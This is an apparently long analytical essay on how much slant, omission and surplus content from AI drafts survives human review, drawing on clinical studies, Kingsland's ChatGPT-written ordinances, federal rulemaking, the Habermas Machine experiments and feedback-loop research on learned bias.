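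None of the medical experiments planted a defensible but one-sided choice and counted how many reviewers contested it. For example, a discharge note might suggest a follow-up visit in two weeks when many doctors would prefer one week. Such a test would be harder to score than one with a false statement, because the researchers couldn't mark a reviewer wrong for agreeing. They would have to give similar doctors drafts with opposite choices and compare the results.

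In the experiment with vows and apologies, participants reported correcting facts in about 31 percent of the drafts, for instance by replacing "Zoom" with a WhatsApp call, but their edited texts kept much of the model's style. Slant differs from style, but it is also spread across a whole text, where no single sentence looks wrong. A reviewer who has just fixed several mistakes may even feel more confident about everything she left alone.

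The climate scientists did contest a judgment when they lowered the confidence level. But they knew of contrary evidence, and their profession has a shared vocabulary for stating uncertainty. A city official choosing a noise limit may have neither. We also can't tell from the study how many one-sided judgments the scientists left in, because nobody had listed them beforehand.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

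*For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognize what isn't there. They are also common. The audit of 50 emergency notes found six drafts with omissions and only one with an invented statement. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 100 clinical summaries by a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had omissions and two had invented content.

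These numbers don't mean that AI drafts omit more than people do. For each of the six omissions in the emergency notes, the researchers looked at what six physicians had written by hand about the same patient. The omitted item was also missing from 21 of those 36 notes, so the researchers concluded that it probably wasn't critical. But the other 15 notes, or 42 percent, did include it. To learn whether the draft led some physicians to leave out something they would otherwise have mentioned, we would have to check whether fewer than 42 percent added the item while editing the draft.

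The way software presents a draft can make omissions even harder to find. In the radiology experiment, the editing screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI draft, whether or not it was correct. This helped readers check for findings the model had invented, but where the model had missed a finding, the draft looked like the normal text around it. A drafting tool for ordinances that highlights its own additions to an older rule would have the same weakness.

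Omissions that editors overlook are also hard for researchers to count. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and assessed 356 of them for accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. This method can count only the omissions that a physician noticed.

The climate scientists' revisions are the best evidence that reviewers can overcome this difficulty. The number of references grew from 26 in the draft to 79 before the final edit, and much of the added material complicated the assistant's account. But the group had unusual advantages. Its 13 members came from different specialties, so one might remember what another forgot. They had also revised the outline before the assistant wrote the report, which let them consider missing topics before there was a full draft to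 correct. And they were writing an assessment, where adding evidence is part of the job. A lone official checking whether an ordinance is ready for a vote has few of these advantages.

### Clauses that nobody would have added

A draft can also contain too much. When ChatGPT drafted the water meter law in Porto Alegre, it added a deadline and an exemption from bills that the councilman had not asked for. Editors may keep such a clause even if they would not have thought of it themselves. In 2021 Gabrielle Adams and colleagues reported that people trying to improve something tend to look for things to add and overlook what they could remove. If that applies to drafts, editors probably keep surplus clauses more often than the clauses' value justifies.

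The climate scientists' work fits this pattern. They dropped only eight of the 131 sentences in the draft report and one of the 82 in the outline, while adding a great deal. But they may have kept the rest because it was useful, so these numbers don't show that anyone missed a sentence that should have been cut. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), the edited translations were also slightly longer than the machine drafts, at 21.77 words and punctuation marks per line compared with 21.10. This is even weaker evidence, since a translator has to convey everything in the source, including sentences that seem unnecessary.

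People do cut drafts when they have a reason to. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a physician who reduced a 103-word draft about a patient's knee and elbow to 59 words. The scoping review of messages to patients found that AI drafts were generally longer than replies doctors wrote themselves. A doctor knows roughly how long such a reply should be, and a busy patient has to read it. Ordinances have no usual length, and an editor may take a surplus clause as a sign of thoroughness.

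Editors also tend to suspect that a clause is there for a reason. An editor who wants to delete a reporting requirement may wonder whether state law demands it, and finding out takes longer than leaving it in. The extra work comes later, for the operator who has to file the reports or the official who has to read them. An experiment could test this by giving one group of editors a rule with a useless clause and another group the same rule without it, then counting how many in the first group delete the clause and how many in the second add it. If most of the first group keep it and nobody in the second adds it, the editors who kept it did so only because it was already there.

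### When human review works better

Expertise has the best evidence in its favor. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and the one physician who kept the invented splint had the least experience of the six. People with doctorates were also more willing to change AI-written abstracts. In all these comparisons, the more experienced people also differed in other ways, such as age and attitude to technology, so experience may not be the only cause. The benefit also applies mostly to errors that have a correct answer. Experience did not stop the legal professionals from following a number they had rolled with dice.

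More time should help editors, but there is little evidence that it does. Deadlines had no detectable effect in the four anchoring studies. Among people who wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant, those who took longer showed less of its slant, but they chose their own pace, so the extra time may not be the cause. We can't infer much from either result about an official who has several weeks. That official can visit the site, call a neighboring city or read complaints from residents, while someone guessing the length of a river learns nothing by waiting another minute. But organizations often adopt AI drafts to save time. The radiologists finished their reports about a quarter faster, and if a city expects similar savings, its reviewers will have less time for this kind of checking.

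These studies do not isolate the effect of accountability, though many people expect reviewers to be more careful when they have to answer for the result, as a doctor does for a signed note or a council member does for an ordinance. Hazra and colleagues offered every editor a bonus for an accepted abstract, so they had no comparison group without an incentive. In interviews, editors said that knowing the source of a text made them feel more accountable. This could explain the higher acceptance of AI abstracts with a disclosed source, but that difference was only marginally significant. Accountability may also direct attention to the faults that others are likely to notice. For example, a city manager may be more likely to catch a false cross-reference, which could embarrass him, than an ordinance's failure to mention water, which few people will ask about.

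Editors seem to resist a draft more when it visibly conflicts with their views. In the social media experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the model. The claim of full consensus on the Atlantic currents was easy to spot for scientists who knew about the dispute. But disagreement doesn't guarantee that people will notice the slant, and many in the social media experiment did not. It also protects least against moderate drafts. An official who wants a 600-foot buffer will probably object to a draft that sets it at 50 feet, but may well leave 500 feet unchanged.

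## Officials reviewing laws and regulations drafted by AI

Officials reviewing an AI-drafted law often have no standard to check it against, whereas translators have the original text and doctors have the patient's record. No published experiment appears to have given working officials drafts of the same rule taking opposing positions, so the best evidence comes from cities where journalists obtained officials' chatbot logs. Kingsland's logs, the most complete, show which clauses came from ChatGPT, and interviews show how well some officials knew those clauses afterwards.

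Most accounts of the logs rely on Hsieh's investigation for Transformer, so they don't independently confirm it. Local news reports from May 2026 separately describe what happened to the data center ordinance.

### The water ordinance and its fees

In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT in one sentence for an ordinance on backflow, the flow of water from a customer's pipes back into the public supply. ChatGPT wrote one and offered to follow it with a "fully formatted ordinance". Tom's Hardware reports that Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then offered a resolution setting fees and inspection deadlines, and after that a guide for city staff and customers. Spell said yes to both. The whole conversation took three minutes, according to El País. Two weeks later the council approved the package with almost no changes to the wording.

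Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before the council voted. But when Hsieh asked about a $50 inspection fee, Gaddy didn't recognize it. He also said that a $25 annual fee for registering each device was a mistake, because owners should have paid it only once.

Gaddy may never have seen the fees. ChatGPT had offered them as a separate resolution, and he said only that he had read the ordinance. If he didn't see them, a more careful reading of the ordinance would not have helped, because the city failed to show its expert the document he was best able to correct. Or he may have read the figures and forgotten them.

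Gaddy knew what the city intended and so recognized the annual fee as an error, but anyone else would have taken it for an ordinary charge. A council member could not have caught it by checking state law or the city code, and would have had to ask Gaddy how often owners should pay.

ChatGPT's offers worked rather like inline suggestions, except that each was for a whole document. Spell could accept a fee resolution without first deciding for himself that the city needed one. If he had written the fee schedule himself, he would probably have called Gaddy for the figures. The conversation took three minutes, but the log doesn't show how long Spell or anyone else spent reading the package in the two weeks before the vote.

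### A borrowed ordinance, passed and withdrawn

Spell gave ChatGPT much more material for the data center ordinance, pasting in DeKalb County's proposed regulations. Published accounts differ on what the model added. Transformer credits ChatGPT with the water and noise standards, whereas Tom's Hardware traces the noise limits and the cooling rule to DeKalb. Both could be right if ChatGPT reworded standards that DeKalb had set.

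Knowing where a number came from helps people decide whether to trust it. A noise limit from DeKalb at least reflects people's judgment about a real place, although DeKalb includes part of Atlanta and Kingsland has about 20,000 residents. A limit that came from the model might not reflect a judgment about any particular place.

The council passed the ordinance on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. The text still referred to the missing Heavy Industrial district. It also still gave the city manager discretion over cooling, though he could approve an alternative only if an engineer certified that it would save as much water. Eleven days later a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centers, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026).

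In April Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell told Hsieh that the city may not have needed one, since the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code. But in early May the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that the city apologized in its notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and raised the question of how the ordinance fits the existing zoning regulations. On May 11 the council voted 4–0 to rescind the ordinance and to stop accepting data center applications for a year.

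The city eventually corrected its mistake, but only after a woman outside the government objected that there had been no hearing. That was easier to raise than whether 500 feet is the right distance, because whether a hearing took place is a matter of fact. Because the council withdrew the whole ordinance, we can't tell which clauses members would have changed. A hearing would also have let residents question those clauses before the vote. Nothing in these accounts suggests that ChatGPT caused the city to skip the hearing, and officials can also forget one when they write the law themselves.

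### What "human review" meant in Kingsland

When Hsieh showed Spell that whole ordinances had come from ChatGPT, Spell replied that "every single ordinance does get human review". He added that the city uses a draft as written if it meets his needs, according to AI Governance Institute's summary of Hsieh's investigation, *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a person can review a draft and change nothing.

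Leaving an AI draft unchanged is sometimes reasonable. In November 2025 Spell typed "Write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland" (Title VI is a federal law against discrimination). The council adopted the result four days later with only the contact details changed. Federal law settles much of what such a policy has to contain, so there may have been little to edit. Cities have more discretion over fees and distances. When those pass unchanged, reviewers either agreed with the draft's choices or didn't notice that there were choices to make.

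A rule that tells staff to check AI text for mistakes would only partly help. Centralia, a small city in Missouri, passed a rule in September 2026 requiring staff to be able to verify the accuracy of anything they generate with AI (KBIA, *'An extra layer of protection'*, 2026). That should catch a zoning district that doesn't exist. But staff can't check whether a $50 inspection fee is accurate until someone decides what the fee should be.

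Kingsland therefore shows that policy choices in an AI draft can pass human review and become law without a responsible official recognizing them. The evidence is unusually direct because the superintendent disowned a fee that the council had adopted.

The case is much weaker evidence of political slant. The annual fee costs property owners more, while the noise and cooling rules restrict developers, so the drafts do not lean consistently to one side. Nobody measured Spell's opinions before and after he used ChatGPT, so we don't know whether the drafts changed them. Because each ordinance had only one draft, we also can't calculate the share of slant retained, even for text that the council adopted almost word for word.

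Kingsland may also be unusual. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. An official who hands over nearly three years of chats may use AI differently from one who refuses. In Bellingham, Washington, staff seem to have edited more. HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that about half of the sentences in a letter from the mayor supporting a grant application fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output.

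In September 2025, the city council in Lawton, Oklahoma, considered a draft with a clearer slant. The mayor had asked ChatGPT how to spend federal money on homelessness "without attracting more homeless", and the council unanimously accepted the recommendations, according to KGOU's *Lawton mayor uses ChatGPT to craft shelter policy* (2025). The slant came from the mayor's question. Council members probably agreed with it, since they unanimously banned unauthorized camping at the same meeting, so their vote doesn't show that they failed to notice the slant.

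But the mayor's question, as reported, gave only an aim, and ChatGPT supplied the means, such as avoiding "highly visible outreach programs". Someone could share the aim and still object that people who need help won't find a program that isn't visible. Reviewers who like a draft's general direction may look less closely at such details.

### Federal regulations and the facts a challenger needs

National governments have begun to consider AI drafts for rules with much larger consequences. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini models. According to ProPublica, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and the department's general counsel said he wanted rules that were "good enough". These remarks describe the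 department's hopes, and outsiders would need to compare Gemini's draft of a rule with the published version to find out how much the staff correct.

A federal regulation normally goes through more review than a city ordinance. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to the important ones and explains its final choice. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court. Each of these steps might reveal a slant that the agency's staff missed.

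Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in 2026 that undisclosed AI drafting weakens the last of these protections, because it leaves challengers without the facts they need. A judge reviewing a regulation usually asks whether the agency considered the relevant issues and gave adequate reasons for its choice. The judge relies mainly on the agency's own record, and presumes that officials did their work properly unless a challenger has strong evidence that they didn't.

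Suppose a model drafts a rule that caps the number of night shifts a truck driver can work, along with two pages of reasons for that number. An official reads both quickly and approves them. The record would look the same if she had spent a month on the question. A challenger arguing that nobody at the agency exercised any judgment would need the prompts, the draft and the edits, but would have little reason to ask for them unless they suspected that a model was involved.

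The objection that reasons are either good or bad, whoever wrote them, is fair when the reasons are clearly inadequate. Junior staff have always drafted explanations for senior officials to sign, and a court can reject a poor explanation without knowing its author. The objection is less convincing when the evidence would support several different limits. Courts leave such choices largely to agencies because agencies are supposed to have applied their expertise, and that assumption fails if no expert considered the alternatives.

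Experience in local government suggests these facts are hard to get. Some of the governments Hsieh contacted refused to release their chats, citing legal privileges. HeraldNet reports that in Washington State, reporters for Cascade PBS and KNKX reviewed city records produced with ChatGPT and found that none disclosed its use, although state guidance calls for labels.

When officials don't disclose their use of AI, people may turn to detection tools, which are a poor substitute. In Fulton County, Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett ran four of her colleagues' resolutions through one and announced that AI had written them. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that Commissioner Marvin Arrington, who had introduced three of them, neither confirmed nor denied it. Even a reliable detector could not have shown whether her colleagues had chosen each provision or merely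 left it in from an AI draft.

New Zealand's trial of AI-drafted explanatory notes is more cautious. A reviewer can compare each statement in a note with the clause it describes, and a mistake in the note does not directly change anyone's legal duties. But a note could still be slanted. It might describe a new police power only as a safety measure, and a legislator who relies on it may not think to ask about privacy.

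### First drafts by people also stick

Defenders of AI drafting say that officials have always started from someone else's text. Ramiro Rosário, the councilman behind Porto Alegre's water meter law, says in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) that councilors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does the same thing in its own way. Arrington likewise compares AI with the staff, attorneys and legislative templates that officials already use.

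Planners borrow text too. The American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice* compares their method to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks of a story. A planner may take the structure of a rule from the existing code or from a neighboring city, and the community then ideally helps to set the specific standards. This practice supports the defenders, and borrowing an ordinance's structure saves work and does little harm. But Kingsland went wrong by also taking the fees and powers, and by never holding the hearing at which residents could have discussed the data center rules.

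Having more reviewers doesn't necessarily lead to more changes. Silicon UK reports that several committees vetted the Porto Alegre law before all 36 council members approved it. Yet Jeantet and Savarese describe the final law as written entirely by AI, so the committees apparently changed little or nothing. Most of the council didn't know that AI had written it. They may have liked the law as it was, since few people would defend charging theft victims for a new meter.

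To judge whether officials correct AI drafts too little, we need to know how much they correct human drafts. The best evidence comes from US federal regulations, because agencies publish both the proposal and the final rule. In 2006 Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules and found that agencies often changed them in the direction commenters had asked for, especially when the comments agreed with one another. Studies by Marissa Martino Golden in 1998 and William West in 2004 found that comments had less influence, with agencies adjusting details but rarely giving up the core of a proposal.

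US law gives federal agencies a reason to stay close to their proposed rules. A final rule has to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which means that people could have anticipated the changes. An agency that wants to go further may have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again. It can therefore end up keeping a draft largely intact even if everyone involved has doubts about it. For the same reason, staff can remove a slant from an AI draft more easily before they publish it than after the public has commented.

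The objection is partly right. A final rule that closely resembles its AI draft is not unusual, since much of a human draft would probably have survived too. But these studies are a rough baseline. Agency staff have usually argued over a proposal before publishing it, and may have consulted the companies it will affect, so many corrections are made before the public sees it. Kingsland's water ordinance, by contrast, went to the council two weeks after a three-minute chat. The studies also follow only one proposal for each rule, so they can't be used to measure how much of a draft's slant survives.

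### What an AI draft adds

The most obvious difference between human and AI drafting is speed. A person who spends a month on a draft has time to run into problems, and the work limits how many rules a city proposes. When AI produces a draft in a minute, review becomes the slow step. Suppose a council can spend ten hours a month reading proposed ordinances. It can give two proposals five hours each, but ten proposals only one hour each. The council would then miss more problems, even if each proposal were as good as before.

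Faster drafting can also help reviewers. Spell told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and visit construction projects. If he had spent some of that time going through the fee schedule with Gaddy, the city might have had a better ordinance than one written by hand. Whether review improves depends on how a city uses the time it saves, and a small, understaffed city has many other uses for it.

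A second difference appears when someone asks for the reason behind a clause. According to El País, when Hsieh asked Spell why a resolution suspending apartment construction contained a certain decision, Spell answered that he would have to ask GPT. A human author often remembers who asked for a clause or which complaint it was meant to address, though she can also forget her reasons or invent better ones afterwards. A reviewer can use what she remembers to decide whether the clause fits. A model asked later will usually produce a sensible justification, whether or not it had anything to do with how the clause got there. A reviewer who accepts that answer learns a possible reason for the clause, but still doesn't know whether anyone at the city considered the question.

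Copying from a neighbor is better in that officials can ask the neighbor why it proposed a rule. Kingsland's officials could have called DeKalb County about its noise limits, but they had nobody to call about the $50 fee.

The third difference would show up only across many governments. Lael Keiser, who studies public attitudes to government AI at the University of Missouri, told KBIA that individuals' mistakes are typically isolated, while an AI model's mistake can affect many people very quickly. She was talking about models designed for specific city functions, but her reasoning also applies to general chatbots that thousands of officials use for drafting. More than 40 percent of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, according to a Gallup figure that Transformer cites.

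Repetition could also weaken one of the better checks a small city has, comparing its rule with those of its neighbors. Suppose a council doubts a 300-foot buffer and finds that eight nearby cities use the same distance. That would be reassuring if each city's planning department had worked it out independently, but would mean very little if they had all accepted the same model's first suggestion. Cities that copy from one another create this problem too, but an official can often trace a copied clause to its source and find out how it has worked there.

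There is little evidence for this risk so far. The experiment with Indian and American writers showed that a shared assistant makes essays more alike, but nobody seems to have tested whether ordinances from different cities are converging too. ChatGPT may also give officials different buffer distances depending on what they ask and what they paste in. A researcher could request a data center ordinance on behalf of 100 real cities, without supplying a source text, and compare the buffers, fees and powers in the drafts. If most of the numbers matched, the researcher could then check how many appear in the rules those cities adopt.

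## Groups revising and voting on AI-drafted rules, including rules for AI

Several people usually read a rule before a council or company adopts it, so a later reviewer may catch a slant that the first one missed. This is more likely if the later reviewers read carefully and bring their own views.

### A simple model of repeated review

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Place a reviewer's unaided view at 0 and the draft at 1. Contact with the draft moves her view a fraction p of the way towards it, which leaves a gap of 1 − p between the draft and what she now wants. Her editing closes a fraction k of that gap, so

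$$
\text{share retained} = 1 - k(1 - p)
$$

Here p represents latent persuasion, and a low k represents anchoring. With k = 0.7 and p = 0.1, the share retained is 0.37. Even if she edits perfectly (k = 1), the share retained is still 0.1, because the draft has moved the view she edits towards.

The table shows what happens when more people review the text one after another, with p = 0.1 throughout.

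| Reviewers | Share of slant retained |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer (k = 0.7) | 0.37 |
| Three equally careful reviewers | 0.05 |
| One careful reviewer, then two who edit lightly (k = 0.2, then 0.1) | 0.28 |
| Three careful reviewers who have all read the original draft | 0.12 |

Three careful reviewers remove nearly all of the slant. But if the second and third edit lightly because they assume the first has already removed it, they barely improve on her result. One more careful reviewer after the first would have reduced the remaining share of the slant to 0.14, half of what the two light editors left.

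In the second and third rows, each reviewer sees only the version the previous one passed on. In the last row, all three have also read the original draft, which has moved each of their views to 0.1. They edit towards that value, so adding reviewers cannot bring the share below 0.1.

The model also assumes that all reviewers would hold the same view without the draft, and that k stays the same however slanted the text is. The second assumption is probably too optimistic, because people may stop editing once a text falls within the range they find acceptable. A second reviewer who receives a partly corrected draft may then change nothing. Because the model reduces slant to one number, it also leaves out topics the draft never mentions.

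Reviewers who know different things should be better at finding those topics, but only if they share what they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this kind of sharing with 138 three-person groups that had to choose the best candidate for a job. Each member had some information that the others lacked. Only 32.6 percent of the groups agreed on the right candidate without help, compared with 56.5 percent when a language model that hadn't been given the answer facilitated the discussion. So a committee can fail to use what its members already know, and AI can sometimes help. Unlike most disputes about rules, though, this task had a correct answer.

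### What a vote can and cannot repair

A vote can cancel out a draft's influence on a minority of voters. Suppose five council members would, without a draft, want data centers to stand 500, 550, 600, 650 and 700 feet from homes. If they can propose any distance and vote on the proposals two at a time, 600 feet wins, because a majority prefers it to anything shorter or longer. If a draft proposing 300 feet changes only one member's preference, from 500 feet to 350, then 600 feet still wins.

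Voting can't cancel out an influence that everyone shares. If the draft moves all five members a tenth of the way towards 300 feet, the winning distance falls from 600 feet to 570. This shift is the same share of the gap that a perfect editor leaves in the model above.

The result is worse when members can choose only among versions of the same draft. Suppose staff turn the 300-foot draft into three options of 300, 350 and 400 feet. All five members vote for 400, though all would have preferred a longer distance. The vote shows only that members preferred 400 feet to the other two options, but it is easy to mistake for agreement that 400 feet is right.

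The council could also reject all three options. But if that would leave the city with no rule, a member who wants 600 feet may well accept 400. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described in 1978 how whoever writes a proposal gains power when voters like the status quo even less. An official who passes on a model's draft can unintentionally give the draft's slant this advantage.

Members can fix more of a draft's problems if they may amend the text freely or send it back, but someone still has to think of any option the draft left out.

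### How the Habermas Machine drafts for a group

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI drafting for groups. The researchers built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Group members first give their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, instead of starting with a text to react to. The system then uses those opinions to write a "group statement" that as many members as possible should be able to endorse.

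A typical group had five people, who never spoke to one another. Each spent five minutes writing a private opinion. One language model turned the opinions into many candidate statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the top candidates.

The members rated and ranked the statements, then criticized the winner in writing. The system used their criticism to produce revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

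Members preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

Criticism improved the drafts, and members chose the revised statement over the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. People might prefer a later version just because they have put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another test in which the machine sometimes revised its statement without seeing the criticism. Members still ranked statements higher when the machine had used their criticism.

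The revisions also gave minorities more weight. On average, 29 percent of a group held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29, and the statements revised after criticism gave it 0.36. This is good evidence that a group can change the balance of an AI draft when its members have written their own views first and can object to it. But the machine also wrote the revisions, so the members never controlled the wording directly.

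### Did the machine move the groups?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points after people used the machine. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

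Some of this shift may be an intended result of deliberation, since a statement that combines several people's reasons can give each of them something new to consider. The researchers found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the deliberation process matters more than the use of AI. But that comparison was exploratory, and human drafts can influence people too.

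The more worrying possibility is that the machine's slant moved people. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed the same nine questions in small groups. If separate groups all move in the same direction, they may have found the same good arguments or absorbed the machine's slant.

There was some evidence of such a common shift on five questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the number of people in prison, from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42 to 57 percent for encouraging national pride. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The changes don't all favor one political side, so a simple left-wing or right-wing slant is a less likely explanation.

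The researchers then checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way. They converted each text into numbers and placed it on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (b = 0.11, P = 0.15), and they concluded that bias in the model did not drive the shifts.

The test does not support a conclusion that strong. The standard error of 0.07 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.25, which does not rule out a real effect. The scale was also imprecise. It explained only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed, and such imprecision usually makes a relationship look weaker. Above all, the test compares groups with one another, so it could not detect a slant that the machine gave equally to every group's statements. A scale from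 agreement to disagreement would also miss much of the slant that comes from framing or omission.

Nobody appears to have compared two versions of the machine that lean in opposite directions, so the share of slant retained remains unknown.

The members' real votes were also limited to options the machine had written. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper about the system, acknowledges that voters could feel poorly represented by the candidates even if the votes are counted fairly. The original system prevented exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse. In the buffer example, this would be like offering a council 390, 395 and 400 feet. The Habermas Machine starts from a better position because it drafts its candidates from the members' opinions, but a view that the drafting model consistently leaves out can't win either election.

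### Objections and later experiments

Some critics think the machine is designed for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues reply to part of this criticism that a group can endorse a statement that fairly describes its disagreement. That works for a summary of opinions, but a rule has to set a single distance or fee, so a drafter can't always just record both sides.

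Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a problem closer to latent persuasion. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worry that participants trusted the machine because they thought it was objective and misunderstood its designers' choices. If so, people may examine its statements less critically than a colleague's. In the model above, trust could both raise p and lower k.

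A later experiment fits this concern. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide real money among charities. The larger of two studies had 675 participants, whose groups had either no facilitator or one of two AI facilitators. One mostly summarized the discussion, and the other watched for problems such as agreeing too early.

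The AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it felt more inclusive, although participation in the transcripts was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money. The researchers did not plan the analysis of individual charities in advance, and looking at nine of them makes a chance result more likely. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to judge an AI-assisted committee by its members' satisfaction or agreement.

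### Repeated contact with a biased model

A committee that uses the same model for every rule may gradually lose the independent views that make its review useful. The closest evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

In one experiment, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the algorithm on accurate labels with a 3 percent bias added, the bias stayed at 3 percent. With random labels and the same bias, it classified every set as more sad. The algorithm seems to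 have relied on the bias more when it had little else to learn from the labels.

New participants then judged 300 sets, each time answering before they saw the algorithm's answer. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they worked with the algorithm and 56.3 percent while they worked with it, rising to 61.4 percent in the last block. They had learned the algorithm's bias, since they couldn't have copied answers they hadn't yet seen.

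People who instead saw answers from other humans did not become more biased over time. This was partly because the humans' answers were less biased than the algorithm's, and partly because people treated the two sources differently. The algorithm's influence grew more slowly when Glickman and Sharot told participants that it was a person, and participants did become more biased over time when told that human answers came from an AI.

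A second task allows a rough comparison with p in the model of review. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and one algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. They completed 30 trials with each of three algorithms. With the biased one, their own estimates ended up about 2 points higher than at the start, or 8 percent of its bias. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm and more trials, people overstated the figure by about 5 points on average, and the error grew as they continued. If p rises similarly with use, more careful editing will not fully offset the increase, because p is what remains even after perfect editing.

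Participants also thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the actual effects were equally large. The accurate algorithm improved participants' own estimates, so repeated contact with a model is harmful only if what people learn from it is wrong or one-sided.

These numbers can't be applied directly to rules. People judged the faces after half a second, without weighing reasons or arguing with anyone, and they received hundreds of answers in one session. A council member may see a dozen AI-drafted ordinances a year and hear residents' objections in between. But the tasks had correct answers, and someone choosing a fee or a distance has none to check against, so she may never find out that her sense of what is normal has shifted.

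Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment by showing people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 percent of the pictures. Afterwards, participants more often picked white men when asked who in a set of photographs was most likely to be a financial manager, but people who had seen abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

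*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) came closer to drafting by using text. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers in photographs, first alone and then with AI advice. In two of the experiments, the advice included descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Stereotyped advice made people's choices more stereotyped, while advice that went against stereotypes removed or reversed their initial bias. Explanations made the advice against stereotypes more persuasive.

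But the advice was on the screen while people chose, so the results may show anchoring without any lasting change in people's views. Glickman and Sharot have better evidence for learned bias, although their tasks were less like editing a rule. No experiment appears to have followed a committee for several months as it reviewed drafts from the same slanted model.

### Who writes the rules for AI systems

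AI companies now publish rules for their own models, and people sometimes use models to help write those rules. The available accounts only partly cover who wrote the first version of each passage and what reviewers changed.

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on short statements and could add their own. Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them for use in training. The statements came from people, so participants were not editing a complete AI draft. However, the statements that researchers supplied at the start could still have anchored participants, and the rewording gave researchers influence over the final principles.

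OpenAI gave models a larger part when it sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four AI-written responses to each, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Spec itself. A model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same responses according to the existing Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time.

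OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, wrote proposals and tested which ones brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The research team revised the proposals during internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

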